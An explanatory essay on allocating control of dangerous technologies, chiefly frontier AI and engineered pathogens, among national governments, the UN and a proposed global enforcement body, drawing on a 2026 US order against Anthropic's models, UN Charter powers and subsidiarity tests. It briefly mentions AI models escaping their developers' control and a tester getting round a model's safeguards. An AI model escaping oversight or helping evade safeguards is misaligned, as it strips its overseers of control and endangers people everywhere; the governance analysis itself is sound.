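# Dividing the control of dangerous technologies between national governments, the United Nations and a global enforcement body

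## The three levels of authority and the tasks to be divided

A few technologies, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the engineering of pathogens, could cause a worldwide catastrophe from inside one country. National governments have most of the control over them, and each makes and applies the law on its own territory. The United Nations (UN) brings 193 member states together to discuss common dangers and, in a few circumstances, can order a state to act. Scholars and some governments have proposed a global body that would check whether everyone keeps to agreed limits and penalize those who do not. No such body exists for AI, and much of the debate is about which tasks it would need to take on and which should stay with national governments and the UN.

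In this debate, a transformative technology is one that can change economies or security worldwide and can also cause a global catastrophe if people misuse or mishandle it. The first half of the definition is close to what economists call a general-purpose technology. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, puts AI in that class alongside money, the steam engine, electricity and computers, all of which spread into many uses and upset social and political arrangements. The second half excludes steam power, which remade the world economy but could not have harmed every country through an accident at a single mill. It includes the tools for engineering a pathogen, which have far fewer uses than steam had, because one release could reach everyone.

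Suppose a company in one country is training a dangerous AI model. The model might escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, and such a failure would harm people in every other country. The legal authority to stop the company nearly always belongs only to the government of the country where it operates. Other governments can protest, offer inducements or withhold supplies, but they cannot send in the police.

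On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

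The episode is good evidence that a national government can act fast, but weaker evidence that national action is enough. The order covered access to finished models but not training, and its stated reason was American national security. The two sides also disagreed about basic facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a tester had got round the safeguards on Fable in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow gap exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. Other governments had no formal say, even though their citizens lost access to the models and might have shared in any harm.

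### National governments

Sovereignty is a state's supreme legal authority within its own territory and its freedom from outside orders it has not agreed to accept. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, makes the "sovereign equality" of members the organisation's first principle. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that covers threats to the peace. An outside authority therefore has two main lawful ways to reach the company in the example. The company's government can consent, usually by joining a treaty, or the Security Council can use Chapter VII. Without either, another state could not lawfully bomb the data centre, because members must refrain from force against one another. The Charter's right of self-defence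 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack.

Inside its borders, by contrast, a government has many ways to control the company. It can tax the company's chips and electricity. It can require a licence to train or sell a model, and revoke that licence. Its officers can search the premises and seize the computers under a warrant. They can also arrest the managers, and prosecutors can then take them to a court that can imprison them. These powers depend on tax offices, police forces, courts and prisons that international organisations do not have. The UN bills its member states, never firms or people. International criminal courts try individuals but rely on states to arrest them. The European Union comes nearest to an exception, since its AI Act, which Natorski describes as the first legally binding international regulation of AI, applies to companies directly.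 The EU can regulate companies this way because 27 governments pooled the necessary powers by treaty.

A government can have the tools to control a technology but no law that says when to use them. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviewed the powers that the US government already held over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The promising ones included the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. It concluded that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The June order supports this conclusion. The government has not published the order's legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely rested on export regulations, which let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter,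 immediately and without public consultation. No government had enforced such controls against access to an AI model before, and it is far from clear that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet is receiving an "export".

The arrangement that followed resembled licensing, although no licensing law existed. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objects that the president took this control without explicit authority from Congress and under rules that outsiders cannot read. The Center is a liberal think tank that regularly criticizes the administration, but its point about secrecy does not depend on its politics. Conner's *The Many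 Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. It was unclear, among other things, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Congress has begun to consider more formal powers. A bipartisan bill, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it judges capable of catastrophic harm.

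A national government also has little direct power beyond its borders. It can exert influence abroad through things it controls at home, as the US government has done by blocking sales of advanced chips to China and as it did, clumsily, in June. But it has very little to withhold from a foreign company that has its own chips, staff and electricity.

### The United Nations, organ by organ

People often speak of "the UN" acting, but the Charter distributes power among several organs, and most of them cannot give orders.

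The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote, and it may discuss almost any international question and recommend action on it. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, though they can reflect the weight of world opinion. The main exception is the UN's budget. The Assembly approves it and fixes each member's share, and a member whose arrears reach two full years' contributions can lose its vote. The Assembly can also set up subsidiary organs without a new treaty, which makes it a convenient place to create a panel or a regular discussion. When a veto stops the Security Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the Assembly can take up the matter under its 1950 "Uniting for peace" resolution, but it can only recommend collective measures, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the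 General Assembly*. So even if two-thirds of the Assembly urged a government to halt the dangerous training run, the government could lawfully continue it.

The Security Council, by contrast, can make decisions that every UN member has agreed, under Article 25, to carry out. It has fifteen members, including five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). To stop the training run, the Council would first have to determine that the run was a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, so the Council has wide discretion. It could then call for provisional measures, such as a pause, or order sanctions, up to a complete break in trade and communications with the country concerned. If sanctions looked inadequate, it could authorise force.

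Each substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully, but this rule does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This matters more for AI than for most technologies. The developers with a clear lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are all American-owned, and Center for American Progress also lists the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among those building frontier models. The Council's strongest power is therefore close to useless against the United States and China, where a dangerous training run is most likely to take place, unless they agree to its use.

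The Security Council also has no means of its own to carry out its decisions. It relies on member states to apply sanctions and supply troops. The UN Charter provided for standing agreements to make national forces available to the Council on request, but states never concluded any.

Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, are more independent of the UN than the phrase "UN family" suggests. Each has its own members and its own founding treaty, which sets its powers. Under an agreement with each agency, the UN can coordinate its work and make recommendations to it, but cannot give it orders. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced a recommendation on the ethics of AI that all its members accepted, though it does not bind them. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui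 and colleagues, 2023) notes that observers hailed it as the first global effort to set norms for AI. The International Court of Justice can give binding judgments between states, but if the losing state refuses to comply, the winner's recourse is to the Security Council, where the veto again applies.

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff but cannot give orders to states. The Secretary-General can bring any threat to international peace to the Security Council's attention under Article 99 of the UN Charter, and can in practice convene meetings. In July 2023 António Guterres spoke to the Council about the risks and promise of AI, and in August he announced an expert advisory body on the subject, but neither step was binding on any state.

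The case for giving the UN the lead rests on the need for coordination between countries. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues argue that AI's risks cross borders, that states cannot regulate them independently, and that without the UN to coordinate, national and regional efforts will overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. This argument is decent, but it does not extend to enforcement, because a state that understands the common rules may still decide to break them.

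### A global enforcement body

A global enforcement body, or global body for short, is a proposed international organisation that could check compliance with limits on a dangerous technology and impose consequences for breaches. It needs the power to impose consequences because an organisation that can only inspect and publish its findings is a monitor. It also needs to carry out inspections, since it would otherwise have to get its facts from the governments with the most to gain or lose.

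Several more modest institutions go by similar names in public debate, but none of them can make a company stop. A forum gives governments a place to talk. The Security Council served as one on 23 September 2026, when company heads and scientists briefed its members on AI at a high-level meeting. A scientific panel weighs evidence and reports on it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new panel on AI, told that meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A standards body writes tests and technical rules that others adopt or ignore.

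At the other extreme, a world government would legislate on any subject it chose, and would tax and police people directly. The global enforcement body would instead have a short list of tasks, for named technologies, under powers that states had granted by treaty. Critics worry that it might grow, but that worry is about how to keep the body within its limits and should not affect how it is defined.

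No organisation of this kind exists for AI. The nearest official proposal came in September 2026, when more than 20 governments called for states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 governments, plus the European Commission. The list of functions in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) does not include any power to punish. Some lawyers would also prefer a dedicated institution to a larger role for existing ones. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, compares the present to the time when states created the International Atomic Energy Agency, after nuclear technology had exposed the limits of national regulation.

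### Eight functions

AI control consists of separable tasks, or functions, that different authorities could perform, so asking whether it should be "national" or "global" tends to be unproductive.

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Scientists report how much a new model could help someone make a pathogen. |
| Setting rules | States agree that no developer may train a model above a certain capability without specified safeguards. |
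| Licensing | A regulator approves a laboratory's application to work with a dangerous virus. |
| Inspecting | Inspectors compare a data centre's chips and records with what its owner declared. |
| Judging breaches | A tribunal decides whether an undeclared training run broke the agreement. |
| Punishing | A court fines the company, or states stop selling chips to the country that sheltered it. |
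| Emergency response | Officials order servers offline within hours of a model escaping its developer's control. |
| Sharing benefits | Countries that accept the limits receive access to advanced models or the vaccines designed with them. |

Maas and Villalobos divide the tasks differently. Their 2023 survey, which Natorski summarises, sorted 47 proposals for international AI institutions under seven headings: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distributing benefits and access. The list of eight leaves out joint research, which is more a way of developing a technology than of controlling it, and treats political consensus and policy coordination as parts of setting rules. The larger change is that it splits enforcement into licensing, inspecting,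 judging and punishing, because a state might well let foreign inspectors into a data centre but refuse to let foreigners decide the penalty.

The proposals at the Security Council's September meeting were uneven in the same way. According to Xinhua, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to verify one another's commitments. These proposals cover assessment, rules, inspection and part of emergency response, but not judging or punishing a state that cheats.

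Separating the functions also helps show what was odd about the June order. The US government assessed the risk, set the condition, decided that Anthropic had failed to meet it and imposed the consequence, all within one dispute and under no published standard. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should replace such improvisation with meaningful standards and a defined process. If states ever gave a global body such powers, they would have to decide whether the officials who inspect a company or a country should also judge it.

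## Tests for deciding which level should do a task

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it adequately. People usually invoke it to keep power local, as when a region objects to a rule made in the capital. But it can also justify moving a task up to a level that can do it adequately, if the town, region and country all lack the means.

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union makes subsidiarity law. Outside the few subjects reserved to it, the EU may act only if its members cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The second condition matters because an international organisation would also fail at many of the tasks that governments fail at, so a national failure alone is not a reason to move a task. The article's proportionality rule limits EU action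 to what the aim requires. By that standard, a global body that has to count the chips in a data centre should have the powers it needs to do so, but no authority over the rest of the company's business.

In *Governing In The Planetary Age*, Blake and Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, apply subsidiarity to problems that span the Earth. They take their wording of the principle from the political theorists Andrew Arato and Jean Cohen, who would settle issues "at the most immediate level consistent with their most adequate resolution". Their main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in one atmosphere, so Blake and Gilman want a planetary institution with binding powers over the climate. But Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis will suffer different damage and need different defences, so they would leave adaptation to cities and regions. National governments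 would lose some powers to planetary institutions and others to cities and regions. Blake and Gilman reject a single world state and propose several planetary institutions with limited authority, including an entirely new one for risks from technology. Nation-states would keep military matters and the distribution of economic goods, among other things.

Leaving military matters to nation-states is a problem for AI and engineered pathogens. Both can be weapons, so a government could run its most dangerous projects under its armed forces. Simon Dalby, who studies environmental security, points out in Sluga, Dalby and colleagues' *Roundtable XXVI-24* (2025) that Blake and Gilman's later book barely discusses national security, often a state's first priority. Dalby rather welcomes the omission, because he thinks security thinking causes many of the problems, but anyone designing controls on AI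 has to deal with national security. He also warns that local rule can mean local tyranny. *The Third Great Decentering*, published in Noema, which also published Blake and Gilman's essay, describes the conflict between group identity and binding planetary authority as a contradiction that nobody has yet reconciled.

Subsidiarity also leaves open what counts as doing a task adequately. For a dangerous technology, five tests help to settle that.

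### Five tests

The first test is whether the harm crosses borders. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and a government that can push harm on to foreigners will tend to accept too much risk, even if it is honest and competent. If nearly all the harm stays at home, the people who suffer it can at least try to vote out the government that allowed it. But some cross-border harm is only weak evidence that a task needs a global body, because almost every policy affects foreigners a little, and two countries that share a polluted river can usually settle the matter by treaty.

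The case for a higher authority is much stronger if one careless country can undo the work of all the others. Lerner (2018) describes this worry fairly in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, although he rejects the conclusion usually drawn from it. He imagines that 194 countries recognise a danger from AI or nanotechnology but one significant country goes its own way. Even the most diligent efforts of the 194 could then be inadequate.

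Another test is whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards. If a country's bad employment rule deprives people of wages, a court can award compensation, the government can repeal the rule, and other countries can learn from the mistake. Nobody can do the equivalent after an engineered pandemic. Irreversible harms therefore call for an authority that can act before anything has gone wrong, which is far more intrusive than one that acts only afterwards.

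A government may also understand a danger and still take too few precautions because it expects a rival to do the same. Companies add to the pressure when they threaten to move to the country with the laxest rules. Rivalry makes a common authority necessary, but it also makes states reluctant to create one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists competition between states as an obstacle that domestic regulators do not face, because fear of unfair outcomes or violence limits how far states will cooperate.

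Reasonable disagreement about a task's goal counts against moving the task to a higher level. People disagree about how generous unemployment pay should be, or how to weigh privacy against convenience, and a single world rule would force one answer on everyone. But almost everyone wants to prevent pandemics. People who share a goal may still disagree about the size of a risk or who should pay to reduce it, but that is a weaker reason to leave the decision to each country.

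The test of whether harm crosses borders should count most, because the other tests matter little if it does not. If harm does cross borders, but each country can protect itself or repair the damage, discussion and common standards through the UN may be enough. Compulsion is easiest to justify when one country can do irreversible harm to the rest and has a motive to risk it. The tests also have to be applied to each function separately, since states may need a common rule on training dangerous models but not a common office to issue the licences.

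*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different list of four reasons for states to act together: harm across borders, companies' ability to shop around for lax rules, differences in governments' capacity, and the need for national systems to work with one another. Of nine areas of AI policy, it finds strong benefits from international action in five, including oversight of companies that provide computing power, evaluation of models and monitoring of incidents. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of data, distribution of chips and reduction of bias.

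Differences in capacity and the need for compatible systems are good reasons for money, training and shared technical standards, but not for a body that can punish. A country that cannot afford to test a model needs help with testing. None of this settles whether a single organisation should handle all the tasks that move to a higher level. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and identifies both advantages and disadvantages of centralising.

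### Weakest links, best shots and sums

Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it, including those who did nothing to provide it. Markets undersupply such goods, as Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Governments are also tempted to leave the work to others. How much harm this does depends on how the countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in 1983, and Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later applied them to international problems.

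Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island on which each resident owns a slice of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so higher walls elsewhere add no protection. This makes the island's protection from the sea a weakest-link good. Cuts in greenhouse gases are additive, because a tonne counts the same wherever it is saved, and a small country that refuses to take part does little damage. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful mission protects the whole world.

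Best-shot goods can generally be left to the few countries able to provide them, and additive goods mainly need the large contributors. Weakest-link goods need every country, including those whose governments lack the money or the will. Enforcement becomes necessary when a government is able to act but unwilling to. When a government is willing but lacks the means, help can be enough. Smallpox, for example, threatened every country for as long as any country had cases, but nearly every government wanted it gone, so the poorest countries mostly needed vaccine, money and staff. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977.

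Small national risks add up quickly. Suppose that twenty jurisdictions host work that could cause a global disaster, and that each has a 2% chance of a disastrous lapse in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty get through the year safely is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one disaster. If all twenty cut their risk to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 9.5%. For n jurisdictions that each run an independent risk p, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

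| Yearly risk in each jurisdiction | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in all twenty | 33% | 98% |
| 0.5% in all twenty | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% in nineteen, 20% in one | 27% | 96% |

These risks are made up, but the pattern is general. Even if every country cut its risk to a quarter, a disaster within the decade would still be more likely than not. One reckless country brings back most of the danger, and the other nineteen can do little about it at home. If they cut their own risks to zero, the yearly chance of a disaster would still be 20%.

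Lapses may not be independent, because they may share a cause. If twenty laboratories rely on the same faulty safety equipment, they will tend to fail together, so the chance of at least one disaster in a year is lower than 33%, but a bad year could bring several. The risks also affect one another. A country that loosens its rules may push its rivals to loosen theirs, and a country that tightens them may drive its riskiest companies abroad, so one cannot change a single figure and assume the other nineteen will stay the same. A frightening near-miss might also make everyone more careful.

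A global body would itself be a shared cause of failure. If it wrote one rule for all twenty jurisdictions and the rule was wrong, they would all have the same weakness. Lerner gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rocket boosters had several seals as a precaution, all vulnerable to the same freezing temperatures. This is a real drawback of centralising, but in the example of twenty jurisdictions above, a shared flaw would need to cause a disaster in about 26% of years to cancel the gain from cutting each country's risk to 0.5%.

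By the same formula, adding teams raises the chance of success on best-shot problems, where only one team needs to succeed. Lerner calculates that if ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. So many countries should look for a vaccine, but very few should handle the pathogen.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that some technologies would demand much stronger government, both within states and above them. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The argument runs roughly as follows:

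1. Technological development will continue.
2. At some point it will produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present political conditions. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
3. Three present conditions create the danger. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
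4. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and so is changing human motives enough to remove the danger.
5. A general ability to survive such technologies would therefore require far stronger preventive policing and far stronger global governance.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Bostrom supports with a thought experiment. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. It was only by chance that physics ruled this out. For the fourth premise, he estimates that halving the number of people with such motives might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons would need only one willing user.

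The most useful part of Bostrom's argument for dividing up tasks is his distinction between preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing is a state's ability to watch its own population closely enough to intercept someone preparing a massacre. Global governance is the ability to make states keep to agreements with one another. If bombs were easy to make, the world would need better policing. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever government struck first, the world would need a way to restrain governments, and watching private citizens would achieve little. A pathogen that could kill billions after a single release would require both. National police would still do the policing, but some higher authority would have to make sure that every state did it, because one state's refusal could be fatal.

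Bostrom describes a deliberately unpleasant form of extreme policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also thinks it is risky to wait for a clear threat before building such capacities, because international agreements can take decades and a dangerous discovery might spread within days.

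He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which people must weigh against other reasons, and he offers no overall verdict. He acknowledges that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. The global governance he has in mind need only handle problems with the very highest stakes. It need not be an international organisation, since one dominant superpower could in theory impose the same controls, so his argument supports enforcement more than it supports giving the task to any particular body.

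Some critics accept the worry but dispute the remedy. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that invention is less random than drawing from an urn. He would map possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. He would also reduce the influence of totalitarian movements, because he thinks they turn people into would-be destroyers, and heavier surveillance could make this worse. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. A map would be valuable, but someone would still have to stop a state that used it to find dangerous technologies.

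*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hostile. It argues that dangerous technologies tend to have antidotes, such as vaccines and better protective equipment against bioterrorism, and that fast, broad progress is the best way to get them in time. This is plausible for many dangers, but it requires every black ball to have an antidote that arrives soon enough. Bostrom points out that there may never be a technology that protects against nuclear weapons.

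### The case for leaving existential threats to nation-states

Lerner argues that national governments handle existential threats better than global institutions would, largely because national governments are accountable. Voters know who governs them and can remove a government that fails. It is much less clear who would vote for the leaders of a global institution, or how anyone could tell whether the leaders had strayed from the majority's wishes. Lerner thinks accountability also makes governments decisive. The United States built the atomic bomb with little help from its allies, and NASA, supervised by Congress, has done most of the searching for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Separate countries can also try different policies and avoid the groupthink of a single institution.

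He adds that a global sovereign would itself be dangerous. Its officials would have modern technology, a noble mission and few people able to overrule them, and might force their will on dissenters. *Enlightenment Values* goes further, pointing out that states have committed the worst massacres in history and that the Mongol conquests alone may have killed more than 10% of the world's population. A world state charged with preventing catastrophe would first have to stay in power, which would give it a motive to crush opponents and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. It also might not solve the problems that justified it. Many national governments still subsidise fossil fuels, even though they have full authority to stop.

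The successes Lerner cites are mostly best-shot problems, which one country can solve for everybody, such as building the bomb or finding an asteroid. Rivalry between countries probably helped. These successes are little evidence of whether separate governments can prevent a lapse that any one of them could cause. The Manhattan Project is also an odd model of accountability, since voters and nearly all of Congress did not know it existed.

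A deeper problem with national accountability is that a government answers only to its own citizens for a risk it imposes on everyone. Foreigners who would die in a pandemic that began in a laboratory have no vote in the country where the laboratory is. Defenders of nation-states can reply that a global body might answer to nobody, which is a serious objection to a powerful body with a vague mandate. The objection is much weaker against a body that inspects a short list of facilities and has no police, army or power to tax, provided that it stays that way.

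Lerner's doubts about feasibility are harder to answer. He argues that countries that expect to gain from AI will not readily give up control over it, and that small groups can experiment cheaply and in secret, so any serious check would need intrusive powers. The second point is now weaker for frontier AI, which requires large and conspicuous data centres, but it still applies to smaller models and to some biology. *Enlightenment Values* raises the related objection that rules mostly restrain people who would have behaved well anyway. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop General Electric and Hitachi from using the method for power stations, but might not stop North Korea from using it for bombs. This is a good objection to rules without enforcement, and may even be an argument for enforcement.

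Neither critic defends complete national freedom. *Enlightenment Values* concedes that moderate global policing of risky technologies "could grab some low-hanging fruit", and notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. Lerner recommends voluntary guidelines for computer scientists, modelled on those that biologists drafted at Asilomar, California, in 1975. But earlier in the same article he doubts, probably rightly, that scientists will hold back from pioneering work when no government forbids it and the rewards are enormous. The two works make a strong case against a world state but a much weaker one against binding limits on a few technologies.

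### Four cases

| Test | Biased hiring system | Unemployment caused by AI | Mail-order DNA for a pathogen | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm cross borders? | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| Can one careless country undo the rest? | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Can anyone repair the harm? | Mostly | Partly | No | Perhaps not |
| Do states have reason to cut corners? | Little | Some | Some | A strong one |
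| Do people reasonably disagree about the goal? | Partly | Yes | Hardly | Not about avoiding catastrophe, but about the price |

A biased hiring system, such as software that marks down women's applications, is mainly a matter for national law. The harm falls on applicants in one labour market, courts can order compensation, and one country's leniency does not weaken its neighbour's rules. Dennis and colleagues likewise list reducing bias among the areas where international action has lower or mixed benefits. The answer is less clear if one company sells the same flawed system in fifty countries and few of their regulators have the staff to examine it, although shared testing would help without any transfer of power. The tests work worst when the government itself wants the discrimination, because the lowest level able to do the task is then the offender. The victims then need an outside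 standard, such as international human rights law.

Unemployment caused by AI also belongs mostly with national governments, which can pay people who lose their jobs, retrain them, or tax the companies that gain. Voters disagree about the right mix of these policies, and Blake and Gilman would leave the distribution of economic goods to nation-states. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign companies' AI has a harder problem, because it bears the harm and has no profits to tax. Governments may also keep taxes on AI companies low because they fear the companies will move to a rival country. These problems are reasons for aid or a tax agreement, and inspectors would not help with either problem.

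The clearest candidate for a binding global rule is the screening of mail-order DNA, which companies make to order and ship to laboratories. A buyer who wants part of a dangerous virus needs only one supplier that does not check its orders, so strict screening in most countries may just send the buyer elsewhere. Screening also costs money, so careless suppliers can charge less. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers should sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that people do not own their own machines. National authorities could license and inspect the suppliers, while a global body set a minimum standard and checked that every country applied it, without having to read the orders itself. The solution is less obvious if cheap desktop machines spread, because governments would then have to watch many users instead of a few companies. A common standard might also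 need a common list of dangerous sequences, and a detailed list would be useful to an attacker.

With a large AI training run, nearly every answer depends on how dangerous the model will be. If it could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, the harm would cross borders and it might be impossible to recall the copies. Competition makes this worse. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. On those assumptions, a global body should limit training and inspect data centres. If the same run will only produce a better translator, national law is enough. People often cannot tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, and in June the US government and Anthropic could not agree on how serious one flaw was in a model that already existed. An agreed threshold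 of computing power would let inspectors act without settling that question for each run, though it would catch some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones.

Governments that agree on the danger could still reasonably disagree about how much to give up to reduce it. A country with few doctors might accept more risk than a rich country would in return for AI that can diagnose disease. Subsidiarity normally handles such differences by letting each country choose. That is impossible here, because a government that allows a dangerous training run exposes every other country to the risk. A global body that forbids the run also denies its benefits to everyone.

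## Welfare, fairness and rights: the case for national and UN responsibility

Citizens of a country that forgoes a dangerous training run may ask who will make up the loss. People usually call this a question of fairness, but in debates about AI "fairness" covers four separate matters: income and jobs within a country, discrimination by AI systems, access to the technology across countries, and a say in decisions. These do not all belong at the same level of government.

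### Four kinds of fairness

Income and jobs should stay with national governments, which already run the necessary taxes, pensions and employment offices. Discrimination, as with the biased hiring system, is also mainly a national matter, but national law works less well when the system comes from abroad or the government itself uses it. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives an example of each. Cancer-detection software trained on patients in rich countries misdiagnoses people in poorer ones because the training data left out darker skin and the local pattern of disease. In Europe, border and asylum systems use AI to check people's identity and credibility, and a mistake could send someone back to persecution. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, attributes such harms to a lack of shared standards. That may be right, but the two cases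 have different remedies. A health ministry can refuse to buy software that fails on its own patients, if it employs someone who can test it. An asylum seeker has to rely on the courts and on the rule in international refugee law against returning refugees to persecution.

Access to the internet and AI processors is too unequal for poor countries to fix through their own laws. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, against up to 91% in Europe. The processors needed for AI often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as rich ones, relative to income, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). Closing these gaps, like other gaps in capacity, requires help more than compulsion, and the UN and the development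 banks know how to organise that help.

It is harder to decide which level should give countries a say in decisions. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) covered seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles agreed by the G20 and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group. The UN is the natural place to hear these countries, since each has a vote in the General Assembly. But a country that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres also needs some influence over the body that sends them, and speaking at the General Assembly doesn't provide it. Any global body would therefore have to give its members a say in its own decisions.

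### The argument for a narrow mandate

The case for keeping welfare and fairness away from a global enforcement body rests on four premises:

1. People reasonably disagree about what is fair and how much to give up for it.
2. Pursuing fairness takes taxes, and taxpayers should be able to remove whoever sets them.
3. A country that gets it wrong can correct the mistake later.
4. A wide mandate would distract an enforcement body from its main task and deter states from joining.

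If all four are true, the body should enforce limits on catastrophic technologies and nothing else.

People disagree about income, and research will not end that. Discrimination is less contested, at least on paper, since more than 180 states have ratified the UN treaty against racial discrimination. That is a reason to use the treaty and its existing committee rather than hand the subject to inspectors of data centres. Governments also agree on the aim of shared access. The declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the text, which is voluntary and non-binding. Sharing is easy to endorse on those terms,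 but governments would disagree again as soon as somebody proposed a contribution from each country.

The premise about taxes is strong, because a global body that could tax companies would need its own auditors and courts, and states would have to trust it far more than a body that counts chips. The argument about voters is weaker, since many governments are not elected, though few people would conclude that a global body should run those countries' welfare policies. Governments can also spend national taxes on an international purpose. Unitaid, a global health agency, receives the proceeds of a charge on airline tickets that participating governments collect themselves. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

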